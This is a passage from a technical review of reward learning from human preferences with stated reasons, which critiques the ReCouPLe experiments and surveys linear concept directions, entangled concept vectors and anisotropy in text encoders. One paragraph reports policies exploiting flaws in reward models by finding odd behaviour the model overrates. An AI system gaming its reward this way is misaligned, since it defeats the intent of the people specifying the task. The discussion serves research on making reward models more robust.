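With two tasks, EC beat BT-Multi by 22 points on picking and 12 on placing. With four tasks, its average lead shrank to about 1.5 points, and it lost on pulling. IC hardly beat BT-Multi with two tasks and fell behind it with four. BT-Multi, which uses no reasons, improved on picking as tasks were added, from 54% with one task to 60% with two and 71% with four.

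Removing the equality loss lowered average accuracy on swapped colours from 87% to 73% with two tasks and from 88% to 75% with four. That 75% is well below the 86% that BT-Multi reached without reasons. The result makes sense because, without the equality loss, r⊥ enters the deployed reward but hardly anything trains it to fit the preferences. Removing the ratio regulariser as well made almost no further difference.

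The amount of data mattered too. With 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000, EC reached 91% on picking. Hwang and colleagues describe the competitors as hitting a ceiling, but on picking, RFP rose from 62% to 76% over the same range and BT-Multi from 60% to 69%. (On placing, both got slightly worse.)

EC still scored 78% on picking and 94% on placing when only a quarter of the comparisons had a reason. The paper compares these figures only with the single-task model, which scored 54% and 83%, though BT-Multi is the closer match. The result is also unsurprising because every missing reason would have been the same sentence.

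Gains were larger when the encoder received camera frames, with 500 comparisons per task and clips of 64 steps instead of 4. With two tasks, EC raised accuracy over BT-Multi from 17% to 71% on picking and from 67% to 99% on pushing. With four tasks, both variants averaged above 98%, compared with 70% for BT-Multi and 89% for RFP. *Causally Robust Preference Learning with Reasons*, an earlier workshop version by Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, reports that IC was sensitive to the weight of the ratio regulariser. In the two-task setting, doubling that weight raised IC's pushing accuracy from 65% to 93% but lowered its picking accuracy from 56% to 43%.

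### Other reasons and a new task

Two further experiments used Meta-World's simulated robot arm and a variety of reasons. The simulator's built-in reward is a sum of parts, such as gripping the puck or bringing it closer to the goal. A program chose the clip with the higher total, then picked one part at random as the stated reason, favouring those that contributed most to the difference. If three parts contributed 2, 1 and 0, their chances of being picked were 67%, 24% and 9%. This imitates a person who usually cites the main factor, but not one who is mistaken about their own reasons.

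In the first of these experiments, a pushing task, good training recordings had a blue floor and bad ones a grey floor, so floor colour alone was enough to tell them apart. The colours were reversed in a version with a wall in the way. When the colours changed at test time, BT-Multi ranked 37% and 23% of pairs correctly in the two versions, while IC ranked 79% and 90%. EC fell between them at 71% and 76%, as one would expect if IC suits varied reasons better.

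The other experiment tested transfer to a new task. The reward models trained on pushing, pushing past a wall, and picking up a puck and placing it beyond a wall, with 2,000 comparisons each. The test task was picking up a puck and placing it with no wall in the way.

| | Accuracy on the new task |
|---|---|
| BT-Multi | 54.7% |
| RFP | 55.3% |
| ReCouPLe-IC | 62.7% |
| ReCouPLe-EC | 66.3% |

BT-Multi was barely above chance, so the reasons did help, but the best method still got a third of the pairs wrong. The test set had only 100 pairs, so each figure has a sampling error of about 5 points. Both ReCouPLe variants were less accurate than BT-Multi on one of the training tasks, pushing past a wall (84% and 82% against 89%).

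The workshop version reports a much bigger gap, with 79% for IC and 33% for BT-Multi on a different held-out task. But its BT-Multi model also scored 33% on a task it had trained on, where a single-task model reached 79%. That baseline's training had evidently gone wrong, so the gap overstates how much the reasons help.

More accurate reward models also led to better policies. Hwang and colleagues reported up to twice the baselines' performance on new tasks, and a correlation of 0.92 between reward accuracy and policy success in Meta-World. Tien and colleagues, by contrast, found that their accurate reward models produced failing policies. One likely reason for the difference is that Hwang and colleagues trained their policies on a fixed set of recordings, which gives the policies less opportunity to discover odd behaviour that the reward model overrates.

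### Meaning, or a shared tag?

Hwang and colleagues tested whether ReCouPLe depends on the exact wording of a reason by replacing "cube is larger" with 16 paraphrases per task. These included synonyms ("cube is bigger"), phrases that named a colour ("red cube is larger"), and negations ("smaller cube is not picked"). EC's accuracy on swapped colours rose from 82.0% to 86.7% for picking and from 94.0% to 96.7% for placing. IC's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.0% for picking and rose from 80.7% to 82.0% for placing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the trajectory encoder extracts the common causal feature and aligns it with differently worded reasons that share a meaning.

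The same result would appear if the vectors worked only as tags, arbitrary markers that several comparisons share. Suppose T5 ignored the "not" in "smaller cube is not picked" and gave the sentence nearly the same vector as "smaller cube is picked". The labels would still mark the recording with the larger cube as better, so training would still align that recording with the vector (or with its opposite, if ψ·θ were negative). The paraphrase test therefore cannot show whether T5 registers negation. The paraphrase "red cube is larger" also fits this explanation, because it names the feature that the reward should ignore, yet including it did no visible harm.

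BT-Multi ranked many pairs by colour even though its task descriptions already contain the words "larger cube". Those descriptions gave it T5's representation of "larger" through θ.

Apart from minor effects of initialisation and the optimiser, training can respond only to the lengths of the text vectors and the angles between them. If all of T5's vectors were rotated by the same arbitrary rotation, a trajectory encoder whose outputs were rotated in the same way would produce exactly the same rewards and losses, because rotations preserve dot products. In the two-task cube experiment, this leaves five numbers: the lengths of the two task vectors and the three angles among the two tasks and the reason. Any information that T5's vectors carry about size can affect the reward only through those five numbers.

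The opposite colours in the two tasks could plausibly explain the gain on the cubes. We can write a recording's score as a × size + b × redness, where each feature of the handled cube is 1 or −1. In the picking data, a large red cube beats a small blue one by 2(a + b). In the placing data, a large blue cube beats a small red one by 2(a − b). A score shared by both tasks must make both margins positive, so a must exceed |b|. That score also gets the swapped picking test right, because the margin there is again 2(a − b).

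BT-Multi can avoid this constraint because it scores the embedding along a different vector for each task, so it can reward redness in picking and blueness in placing. ReCouPLe uses the same direction, ψ, for both tasks, and the equality loss discourages the rest of the reward from adding a separate preference. This would also explain RFP's weak results with numerical inputs. RFP trains a score on the same shared axis but doesn't tie the deployed reward to it.

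ψ need not mean "larger" for this explanation to hold. Any fixed vector would work if its dot products with the two task vectors were nonzero and had the same sign. A random vector would usually meet this condition because the task descriptions are similar. If the cosine between the task vectors were 0.9, for example, the signs would agree 86% of the time. The explanation has limits, because a flexible encoder could identify the task from the movements and apply a separate colour rule to each task. That may be why EC reached only 82% on picking.

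Earlier research used the same kind of contrast without verbal reasons. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a classifier for coloured digits that learned to ignore colour and use shape. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) explains that this was possible because the link between colour and label differed in strength between two training sets. In the cube tasks the link is reversed, which is a stronger hint. BT-Multi's improvement with more tasks also fits this account. With images, its accuracy on picking rose from 17% with two tasks to 53% with four.

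Hwang and colleagues report no control with a random vector in place of the reason. In each of their experiments with a misleading colour, the colour pointed in opposite directions in different tasks. They never tried ReCouPLe on a single task, where one constant reason could not separate size from colour because φ·ψ would be just another trainable score that has to fit the same comparisons. The published results show that the method can reduce causal confusion, but they do not show whether the content of the sentence contributes to that reduction.

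Arbitrary tags have worked well in image classification, a related setting. In *Fix your classifier*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2018) trained image classifiers with fixed, random, mutually orthogonal class vectors. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a standard network reached 75.3% accuracy with these vectors, the same as with learned ones. But in a language model, where the classes are words, random vectors did poorly. Fixed vectors that reflected word meanings did much better, though still somewhat worse than learned ones. Hoffer and colleagues suspect that similarities between classes matter when the classes are closely related.

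Robot policies show a similar pattern. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained one policy on 18 kitchen tasks and changed only how it received the instruction.

| Instruction given as | Success |
|---|---|
| nothing | 11.3% |
| an arbitrary code for each task | 37.4% |
| frozen T5 vectors | 44.5% |
| frozen NeoBERT vectors | 55.6% |

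An arbitrary code provided most of the benefit of T5, even though the test instructions were new paraphrases. A better text encoder added a good deal more. The comparison with ReCouPLe is rough because these policies received one vector per token instead of one per sentence, and each result comes from a single training run.

Meaning is most likely to matter in the transfer experiment. The reward for the new task uses a description that was absent from training, and an arbitrary code for that task would have pointed in a direction the encoder had learned nothing about. The new description's similarity to the old ones must therefore help, but BT-Multi had the same descriptions and gained little from them. Similarities between the reasons may also have helped. "Pushes puck toward goal after clearing wall" and "carries puck toward goal after clearing wall" probably have similar vectors, so training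 on one would also affect the other. Giving each reason its own arbitrary code would remove that overlap while still marking which comparisons share a reason, but nobody has measured how much of the 12-point gain would remain.

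## Are concepts directions in embedding space, and does each direction carry only one?

A reason vector can do more than an arbitrary code only if the encoder arranges its embeddings by meaning. Many researchers expect this arrangement to be linear, so that each concept has its own direction and moving an embedding along that direction changes only that concept. This expectation combines several claims, some stronger than others, and a reward designer needs more than the weakest one to be true.

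### Three claims about linear structure

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) distinguishes three notions of linearity. Let φ(x) be the embedding of an input x, and let x′ differ from x in only one concept, such as the size of a cube.

Linear separability, the weakest notion, means that a linear classifier can read the concept out of the embedding. There must be a vector w and a number b for which w·φ(x) + b is positive when the cube is large and negative when it is small. Directional linearity means that changing the concept always moves the embedding along the same direction v, though perhaps by different amounts α:

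$$\phi(x') - \phi(x) = \alpha v$$

Additive linearity requires the same amount every time, so α is always 1. An embedding is then a sum of vectors, one for each property of the input. The following invented embeddings show the difference.

| | Small blue | Large blue | Small red | Large red | Shift when a blue cube grows | Shift when a red cube grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable only | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |
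| Also directional | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Also additive | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In every row, the cube is large exactly when the first number exceeds 0.5, so a classifier can read size without error. But suppose the reward is the dot product with an imperfect sentence vector, (1, −1). In the first row, enlarging a blue cube raises the reward by 1, while enlarging a red one lowers it by 1. In the second row both changes raise the reward, by 1 and by 2. In the third row both raise it by exactly 1. An imperfect axis therefore behaves consistently across contexts only if the embeddings have one of the stronger properties. (The formal definition of directional linearity also allows α to be negative, so a designer would still have to check the sign.)

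Separability is also easy to obtain when the embeddings have more dimensions than there are labelled examples, because some linear classifier will then fit almost any labelling, even a random one. Accuracy on new examples is a better test, but it doesn't show which features the classifier uses.

### From word analogies to a formal account

The best-known early evidence that concepts correspond to directions came from word embeddings. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector close to that for "queen". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) lists later reports of linear structure in large language models. Park, Choe and Veitch formalized this idea. Freenor and Alvarez (2025) explain in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric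 Rotation* that the formal account unified three practices: subtracting embeddings, fitting linear classifiers, and adding a vector to a model's internal state to steer its output.

The account also exposes a problem with angles. A language model scores each possible next word y after a context x by the dot product of a context vector λ(x) and a word vector γ(y). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates how both can be transformed without changing the model's predictions. For any invertible matrix A and any constant vector γ₀,

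$$\big(A^{-\top}\lambda(x)\big)\cdot\big(A(\gamma(y)-\gamma_0)\big) = \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y) - \lambda(x)\cdot\gamma_0$$

The last term is the same for every word, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. But A generally changes the angle between two contexts or two words, so the model's predictions do not determine whether two concept directions are orthogonal. Park and colleagues chose a version in which concepts that can vary independently have orthogonal directions, which makes this orthogonality partly a convention. They also require that adding a concept's vector to a context leave the probabilities of other attributes unchanged, much as a faithful direction must ignore other concepts.

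*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as equivalent. If two representations are equivalent whenever an invertible matrix maps one to the other, then separability, shared directions and additivity carry over between them, but angles do not. Rewards built from cosines also depend on angles. T5's original training never compared sentence vectors by angle, which may be why *Sentence-T5* found that the plain cosines between these vectors matched human ratings poorly.

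### The same change in different contexts

Sonthalia and colleagues tested directional linearity in 46 image encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP models. They chose ten changes, such as two to three or clean to dirty, and collected pictures of each in several contexts. For the change from two to three, the contexts were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered objects.

It is hard to find two photographs that differ in only one concept. The researchers therefore took, say, 100 pictures of two fingers and 100 of three, and paired them so that the total distance between partners' embeddings was as small as possible. Subtracting the embeddings in each pair gave a difference vector. Direction consistency is the average cosine between these differences and a common direction:

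$$\mathrm{DC}(S,S') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\big(\Delta_t^{S'},\,\hat v^{S}\big)$$

Here v̂ is the average difference in context S, and the Δs are the individual differences in context S′. When both contexts are the same, the average leaves out the pair under test. The researchers then checked whether each figure was significantly higher than the one for randomly chosen pairs. The table gives the share of these tests that succeeded.

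| Change | Within one context | Across contexts |
|---|---|---|
| dog → horse | 100% | 99.3% |
| young → old | 100% | 94.6% |
| ancient → modern | 100% | 81.7% |
| clean → dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| 2 → 3 | 100% | 46.9% |
| cooked → raw | 97.8% | 44.7% |
| dry → wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| all ten changes | 99.1% | 52.2% |

Nearly every encoder had a detectable direction for a change within one context, but only about half of the comparisons across contexts showed a shared one. Sonthalia and colleagues use the term "fragmented linearity" for strong local structure without a shared direction. They suggest that young and old look similar across contexts because wrinkles appear on both faces and hands, whereas three fingers and a handwritten 3 have no obvious visual feature in common. Dry → wet and ancient → modern both used 30 images per class and context, so sample size cannot explain the contrast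 between them.

A significant result can still reflect weak agreement. One CLIP model passed all 12 cross-context tests for 2 → 3, but its cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within contexts. The cosines are low partly because individual pairs also differ in irrelevant ways. Dividing the average cross-context cosine by the average within-context one roughly corrects for this noise. The estimated cosine between the average directions of two contexts is then about 0.3 for this CLIP model and about 0.4 for a SigLIP model. For an encoder trained on image labels, it is about 0.1 or less, even for the pairs of contexts that passed the test.

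Fragmentation does not rule out a useful shared axis. If m contexts have directions of length 1 and any two of them have cosine c, the average direction has the following cosine with each:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)c}{m}}$$

With four contexts and c = 0.3, this is 0.69, and with c = 0 it is still 0.5. So a frozen encoder with fragmented directions could still give a positive score change in every context, although less of the axis would be devoted to the concept in each. This is the best case, and the vector of a sentence such as "the cube is larger" may not lie near the average direction.

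Encoders with stronger local structure also shared directions more across contexts. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.38 to 0.89 across the ten changes. Some of this correlation may be an artifact, because pairs with fewer irrelevant differences raise both measures even if the contexts share no more. But in encoders with more sharing, a direction estimated in one context also classified images from another more accurately, which is harder to explain by noise in the pairs. The classification test used a few images from the new context to re-estimate the midpoint between the classes. A raw reward has no such correction, so it can rank images correctly within a context and still score one context higher than another.

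### Why generalisation calls for orthogonal directions

Fragmented or overlapping directions should matter most when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved a result about this case in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider k concepts with two values each, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. They keep the encoder fixed and train a linear classifier for each concept on embeddings of some of the combinations, using gradient descent with logistic loss.

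The theorem assumes that generalisation succeeds in a strong sense. The classifiers must be able to represent every combination, they must classify every combination correctly after training on any permitted sample, and different permitted samples must lead to the same predicted probabilities. A permitted sample contains either just over half of all combinations, chosen freely, or one starting combination and k others that each change one concept. Under these assumptions, the embedding of a combination c must be a sum with one vector per concept, and the differences that belong to different concepts must be orthogonal:

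$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0})\cdot(u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad (i\neq j)$$

Additivity alone does not ensure that a classifier works on new combinations of concepts. Suppose a small blue cube has the embedding (0, 0), enlarging it adds (2, 0), and painting it red adds (1, 2). A size classifier trains on the small blue, large blue and large red cubes, at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 2). On separable data, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the line where the first coordinate equals 1. The unseen small red cube, at (1, 2), lies on that line, so the classifier cannot label it small or large. If painting added (0, 2) instead, the two changes would be orthogonal, and the small red cube would lie at (0, 2), on the small side of that line.

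Uselis and colleagues also proved the converse for the same setting, that embeddings with this structure generalise as required. But the theorem does not imply that encoders in use have the structure. It assumes that every retraining yields identical probabilities, which they acknowledge is an idealisation. It also doesn't establish where a sentence vector points, and its list of concepts doesn't record which object has which property. Finally, an embedding with d numbers has room for at most d directions that are exactly orthogonal to one another, and people can name far more concepts than that.

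The researchers found part of the predicted structure in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO models (DINO learns from images without text). Sums of one vector per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variation relevant to the concepts, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The average cosine was about 0.54 between differences within one concept and about 0.1 between differences from different concepts. The average cosine across concepts was 0.32 in an encoder with random weights, so training had moved the directions closer to orthogonal. Encoders closer to the additive structure also classified unseen combinations more accurately.

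These results are more encouraging than those on fragmented linearity, probably because of the pictures used. One of the main datasets, for instance, contains simple shapes that vary in position, size and colour, so every picture has much the same visual context. A robot that always works at one table may be closer to this case than to the jump from pictures of fingers to handwritten digits.

### Rotations instead of shifts

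Many sentence encoders scale their vectors to length 1, which puts every embedding on a sphere. This makes additive linearity hard to satisfy exactly. If n is the vector of a sentence and adding v must give another vector of length 1, then

$$\lVert n+v\rVert^2 = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\cdot v = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v\rVert^2$$

The same shift can therefore apply only to sentences that have the same dot product with v. Freenor and Alvarez propose treating a change of meaning as movement along the curved surface instead. Their method, RISE, starts with pairs of sentences, such as a plain request and a politer version. It rotates each pair so that the first sentence lands at a common reference point, then averages the directions and distances to the second sentences. To predict how the same change would affect a new sentence, RISE rotates the averaged arc back to that sentence's position and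 moves the sentence's vector along it. The direction of movement in the original space therefore depends on the sentence's starting position.

The researchers tested negation, conditional phrasing and politeness in seven languages with three embedding models, and used two English datasets. They scored each prediction by the cosine between the predicted vector and the real vector of the changed sentence.

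| Method | Grammatical pairs, English | Related sentences, English | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| average difference on the sphere | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| one fixed rotation for all sentences | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The results support curved movement, but not RISE in particular, because the average difference on the sphere does just as well. Neither baseline is an ordinary straight shift, so the table also doesn't show that such a shift would do worse. And the scores lack a natural zero point. A sentence and its politer version may already have a high cosine before any method has moved one towards the other. (Another table in the same paper gives RISE an average of only 0.66 on the related sentences.)

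The main consequence for a reward with a fixed axis is that the same change of meaning may add different amounts to the score, depending on the starting point. A straight axis is a good approximation over a small region of the sphere, where the curvature hardly matters. The curvature matters more when a designer reuses one sentence across tasks whose embeddings lie far apart.

### What concept vectors pick up along the way

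A direction can be consistent and still carry several concepts. Most of the evidence comes from concept activation vectors, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study what image classifiers respond to. A researcher collects pictures with and without a concept, such as stripes, and records the network's activations (its internal vectors) for both sets. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. Its weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary between them, is the concept activation vector. A simpler version subtracts the average activation for pictures without the concept from the average for pictures with it.

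Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call a concept vector entangled if it also gives higher scores to another concept. They trained networks on three versions of a dataset of simple coloured shapes. When colours and shapes varied independently, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always occurred together, the vectors were nearly as similar as repeated estimates of the same concept's vector. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours had negative cosine similarity, so the vector for "red" also encoded "not blue" and "not green".

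Such mixtures can arise even if the encoder itself keeps concepts perfectly apart. Suppose embeddings are additive, a concept A contributes the difference d_A, and another concept B contributes d_B. Subtracting the averages then gives

$$\bar z_{A} - \bar z_{\text{not }A} = d_A + \big(P(B\mid A) - P(B\mid \text{not }A)\big)\,d_B$$

If 90% of large cubes are red but only 10% of small ones are, the estimated size direction includes 0.8 times the redness difference. If the size and redness differences are orthogonal and equal in length, the cosine between the estimated and true size directions is 0.78. If there are also as many large cubes as small ones, the estimated redness direction includes 0.8 times the size difference, and the cosine between the two estimates is 0.98. A trajectory encoder trained on comparisons in which size and colour coincide can associate a reason vector with the same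 kind of mixture.

Adding counterexamples helps a classifier more than it helps a difference of averages, because a few small red cubes can teach a classifier that redness is unreliable but barely change an average. But ordinary photographs contain few such counterexamples. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) tested how much concept vectors depend on features that only accompany a concept. It used ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 148 kinds of object, with 50 pictures that contained the object and 50 that didn't for each.

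For each object, they first trained an ordinary linear classifier, or probe. They then trained a second probe to tell the first probe's false alarms, which were pictures wrongly marked as containing the object, from other pictures without it. The second probes detected their objects with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes, even though they had never been trained on pictures of those objects and the one for "horse", for example, might have learned to recognise pasture instead. The average cosine between an object's two probe vectors was 0.62. By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often share a room, had a cosine of 0.44.

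Some of the overlap may come from the objects rather than their backgrounds. A false alarm for "horse" could be a cow, which has similar legs and a similar coat. To isolate the effect of the background, a separate test replaced the background of each test picture with a random one. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, where chance is 50%. Some of that drop may have occurred because pasted backgrounds look unnatural, but a probe that had learned only the object should have lost much less accuracy. Probes trained on outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59%, so they were less accurate on normal pictures but relied less on the surroundings.

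Projecting the second probe's vector out of the first removes the component they share. With a cosine of 0.62 between them, this removes 38% of the first vector's squared length. For "car", synthetic images that strongly activated the remaining vector contained far less road and vegetation. The same operation could remove redness from a sentence vector for size, given a reliable vector for redness.

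Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, separate many concept vectors at once. They add a penalty to the training of the vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of C is a concept vector, so if every row has length 1, CCᵀ contains the cosines between them. The penalty is zero when every pair is orthogonal. On photographs of celebrities with 40 labelled attributes, the method made the vectors almost orthogonal, and the average AUC fell only slightly. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a picture with the attribute above one without it. The effect on AUC varied by attribute, with "pale skin" gaining the most and "young" losing the most. When α was too large, AUC dropped sharply because the vectors became orthogonal without pointing to their concepts.

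The separated vectors also worked better for editing. Adding the original "necktie" vector to an image generator's internal code produced moustaches and glasses as well as a necktie, whereas adding the separated vector produced mainly a necktie. In another test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so the classifier learned to use the timestamp as a shortcut for identifying blond people. They also added white boxes that often appeared with the timestamp. Removing the original timestamp vector from the classifier's activations made it less accurate on clean pictures. When they removed the separated vector instead, the classifier did well both on clean pictures and on pictures that all carried the timestamp.

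This method separates only the concepts on its list, so a feature that nobody labelled can remain in every vector. Two random vectors with hundreds of entries are usually almost orthogonal, so orthogonality is not evidence that the vectors are meaningful. If the encoder represents two related concepts by overlapping directions, making those directions orthogonal makes at least one of them less accurate.

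### Text directions and labelled directions

All of these vectors come from labelled or paired examples, whereas a reason vector comes from a sentence. Few studies have directly measured the angle between the two kinds of vector. The correlation that Rocamonde and colleagues used for CLIP rewards is close to such a measurement, because its formula includes the difference between average image vectors, which is the simpler kind of concept activation vector. But that difference may itself mix several concepts, so a high correlation would not prove that the sentence vector encodes only the intended one.

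A related line of research uses text to label images instead of using the sentence vector as the axis. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, study systems that turn an image embedding into scores for named concepts and then classify the image from those scores. Since human labels for the concepts are often missing, a vision-language model such as CLIP may supply them. The researchers show that the pattern of its mistakes matters more than their number. The case of ordinary least squares makes this clear. If the supplied label is the true label plus an error e, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings z, the fitted direction is

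$$\hat w = w^{*} + \Sigma^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, e)$$

where w* is the direction that true labels would give. Errors unrelated to the embedding add nothing on average. But if the model always labels clouds as sky too, the error varies with the presence of clouds and tilts the "sky" direction towards them. A direction from true labels can also fail when it moves to a different collection of images, even if the meaning of the concept stays the same.

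Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that classification accuracy can stay competitive when random directions replace the concept directions. With enough random directions, the final classifier can reconstruct the original embedding without relying on the directions' supposed meanings. Good results on the final task are therefore weak evidence that a named direction carries its concept, as the robot pretraining with snippets of Shakespeare also suggested.

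Other studies compare text vectors with images. *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) fitted a linear map from the embeddings of ordinary image encoders to CLIP's space, then compared the mapped embeddings with vectors of text descriptions. This allowed encoders that had never trained on text to classify images from descriptions, sometimes more accurately than CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) used text to derive concept vectors inside Gemma 3 4B, which processes both text and images. In the early and late layers, these vectors had reliably higher cosines with matching images than with mismatched ones, although the absolute values were erratic. Both results show that text vectors can pick out the right images, but entangled vectors can often do this too, since a "horse" vector that also encodes pasture will still match most photographs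 of horses.

Angles in CLIP are also hard to compare in practice because its text and image embeddings occupy separate cones. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) therefore subtracts the average text vector from text embeddings and the average image vector from image embeddings before using them together. Without this step, a low cosine between a sentence vector and a labelled direction could come from the gap between the cones instead of a mismatch in meaning.

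With a text-only encoder such as T5, there is no labelled direction to compare with the reason vector until someone trains a trajectory encoder. One could then average the trajectory embeddings for large cubes and for small cubes, with colours balanced, and measure the angle between the difference of the two averages and the reason vector. The colour-swapped tests by Hwang and colleagues do not measure this angle, and even the toy vector (4, 3), which has a large redness component, would pass them.

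## How much of a sentence's vector is shared with every other sentence?

An encoder may give similar vectors to unrelated sentences, such as "The cube is larger" and "the arm avoids the wall." Many encoders give every sentence's vector much the same component, so a projection onto one sentence's vector measures that component along with the concept. The shared component makes the embeddings spread unevenly, which researchers call anisotropy. The term also covers embeddings that vary mostly along a few directions, which causes different problems.

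### Measuring the shared component

The usual measure is the average cosine between randomly paired sentences. It is near 0 if the vectors spread evenly around the origin and near 1 if they crowd together. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) also computes the mean-norm ratio, which is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors. The two are closely related. If x and y are vectors of length 1, drawn independently from a collection with average m, then

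$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[x]\cdot\mathbb{E}[y] = \lVert m\rVert^2$$

If the average cosine is 0.8, the average vector has a length of 0.89. The part that distinguishes a typical sentence from the average has a length of only about 0.45.

Suppose an encoder turns "the cube is larger" into (2, 1, 0) and "the arm avoids the wall" into (2, 0, 1). Their dot product is 4 and both have length √5, so their cosine is 0.8. A trajectory vector that points along the first sentence's vector therefore has 80% of its length along the second, whether or not the arm went near a wall. Subtracting the shared component (2, 0, 0) leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal, so no overlap remains. But if "the larger cube avoids the wall" were (2, 1, 1), its cosine with "the cube is larger" would still be 0.71 after the subtraction, as it should be, since both sentences mention size.

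The average cosine depends on how far the cloud of vectors lies from the origin, not on the cloud's shape. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) explains that the average cosine approaches 1 whenever the average vector is long enough, even if the vectors vary equally in all directions around that average. Other measures describe the shape. One is the share of the variance along the top principal direction, the direction in which the vectors vary most. Another is IsoScore, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the variance spreads more evenly over all dimensions. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) points out that shifting every vector by the same amount leaves IsoScore unchanged.

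Average cosine and the top direction's share of the variance can disagree. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) compared four Turkish text encoders and found average cosines from 0.78 to 0.98, but the top direction held only 6% to 9% of the variance in each. The sentence vectors from these encoders share a very large component but still differ from one another in many directions.

### What researchers have found in text encoders

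In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh reported that the average cosine between words in BERT and GPT-2, another early language model, approached 1, and described their embeddings as occupying a "narrow cone". A year earlier, Jiaqi Mu and Pramod Viswanath had found that a few top directions dominate word embeddings, and had proposed removing them. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) then split the cosine into its contributions from single dimensions, which are the separate numbers in the list:

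$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A few "rogue" dimensions with very large values accounted for most of the sum. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 inside the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of two other models.

Researchers initially attributed the shared component to rare words, whose vectors training pushes in a common direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, also found high average cosines in models that read single characters or bytes, and in models of speech and images, so rare words cannot be the whole explanation. They suspect the cause is the attention mechanism, which determines how strongly each token influences the others. Adding a common component to the inputs of an untrained layer made its attention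 concentrate on fewer tokens, which trained models often need.

Mean pooling probably makes the shared part a larger fraction of a sentence's vector, because averaging partly cancels the differences between tokens but keeps what they have in common. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports an average cosine of 0.34 between BERT's word vectors. If the unshared parts of those vectors were independent, averaging ten of them per sentence would give sentence vectors with an average cosine of 0.84. The real increase should be smaller because words in a sentence are related.

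The average cosine would be most useful to reward designers for T5, which Hwang and colleagues used to embed their reasons, but a brief search found no published value for sentence vectors from its frozen encoder. Godey and colleagues include T5 in their plots, but they measure single tokens and combine the encoder's layers with the decoder's, and the decoder is far more anisotropic than a typical model. The best evidence is indirect. Ni and colleagues attribute the poor match between T5's raw cosines and human similarity ratings to anisotropy. Larger models did not fix the mismatch, with rank correlations of 0.56 for the base model, 0.51 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.58 for the 11-billion-parameter model. They note that T5's original training task, filling in missing stretches of text, does not reward spreading sentences apart. A large shared component is therefore likely, but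 the 0.8 in the example above is only an illustration.

The figure also depends on the text. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.28 between invoices with all-MiniLM-L6, a popular sentence encoder that averages only 0.02 on general sentences. Adding the same field labels, such as "Vendor Name", to every invoice raised the average to 0.50. Stated reasons are at least as repetitive. Hwang and colleagues list 15 reasons for their Meta-World tasks, and 13 of them contain the word "puck".

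### Choosing a caption is easier than scoring a state

CLIP and similar encoders became popular because they are so good at picking the right caption for an image. This is weaker evidence that they would work well as rewards than it seems, because captioning compares several sentences for one image, whereas a reward compares many images under one sentence. The invented example below uses the two sentence vectors above, with a fourth entry of 0 added to each. The fourth entry of each image vector represents the image's background.

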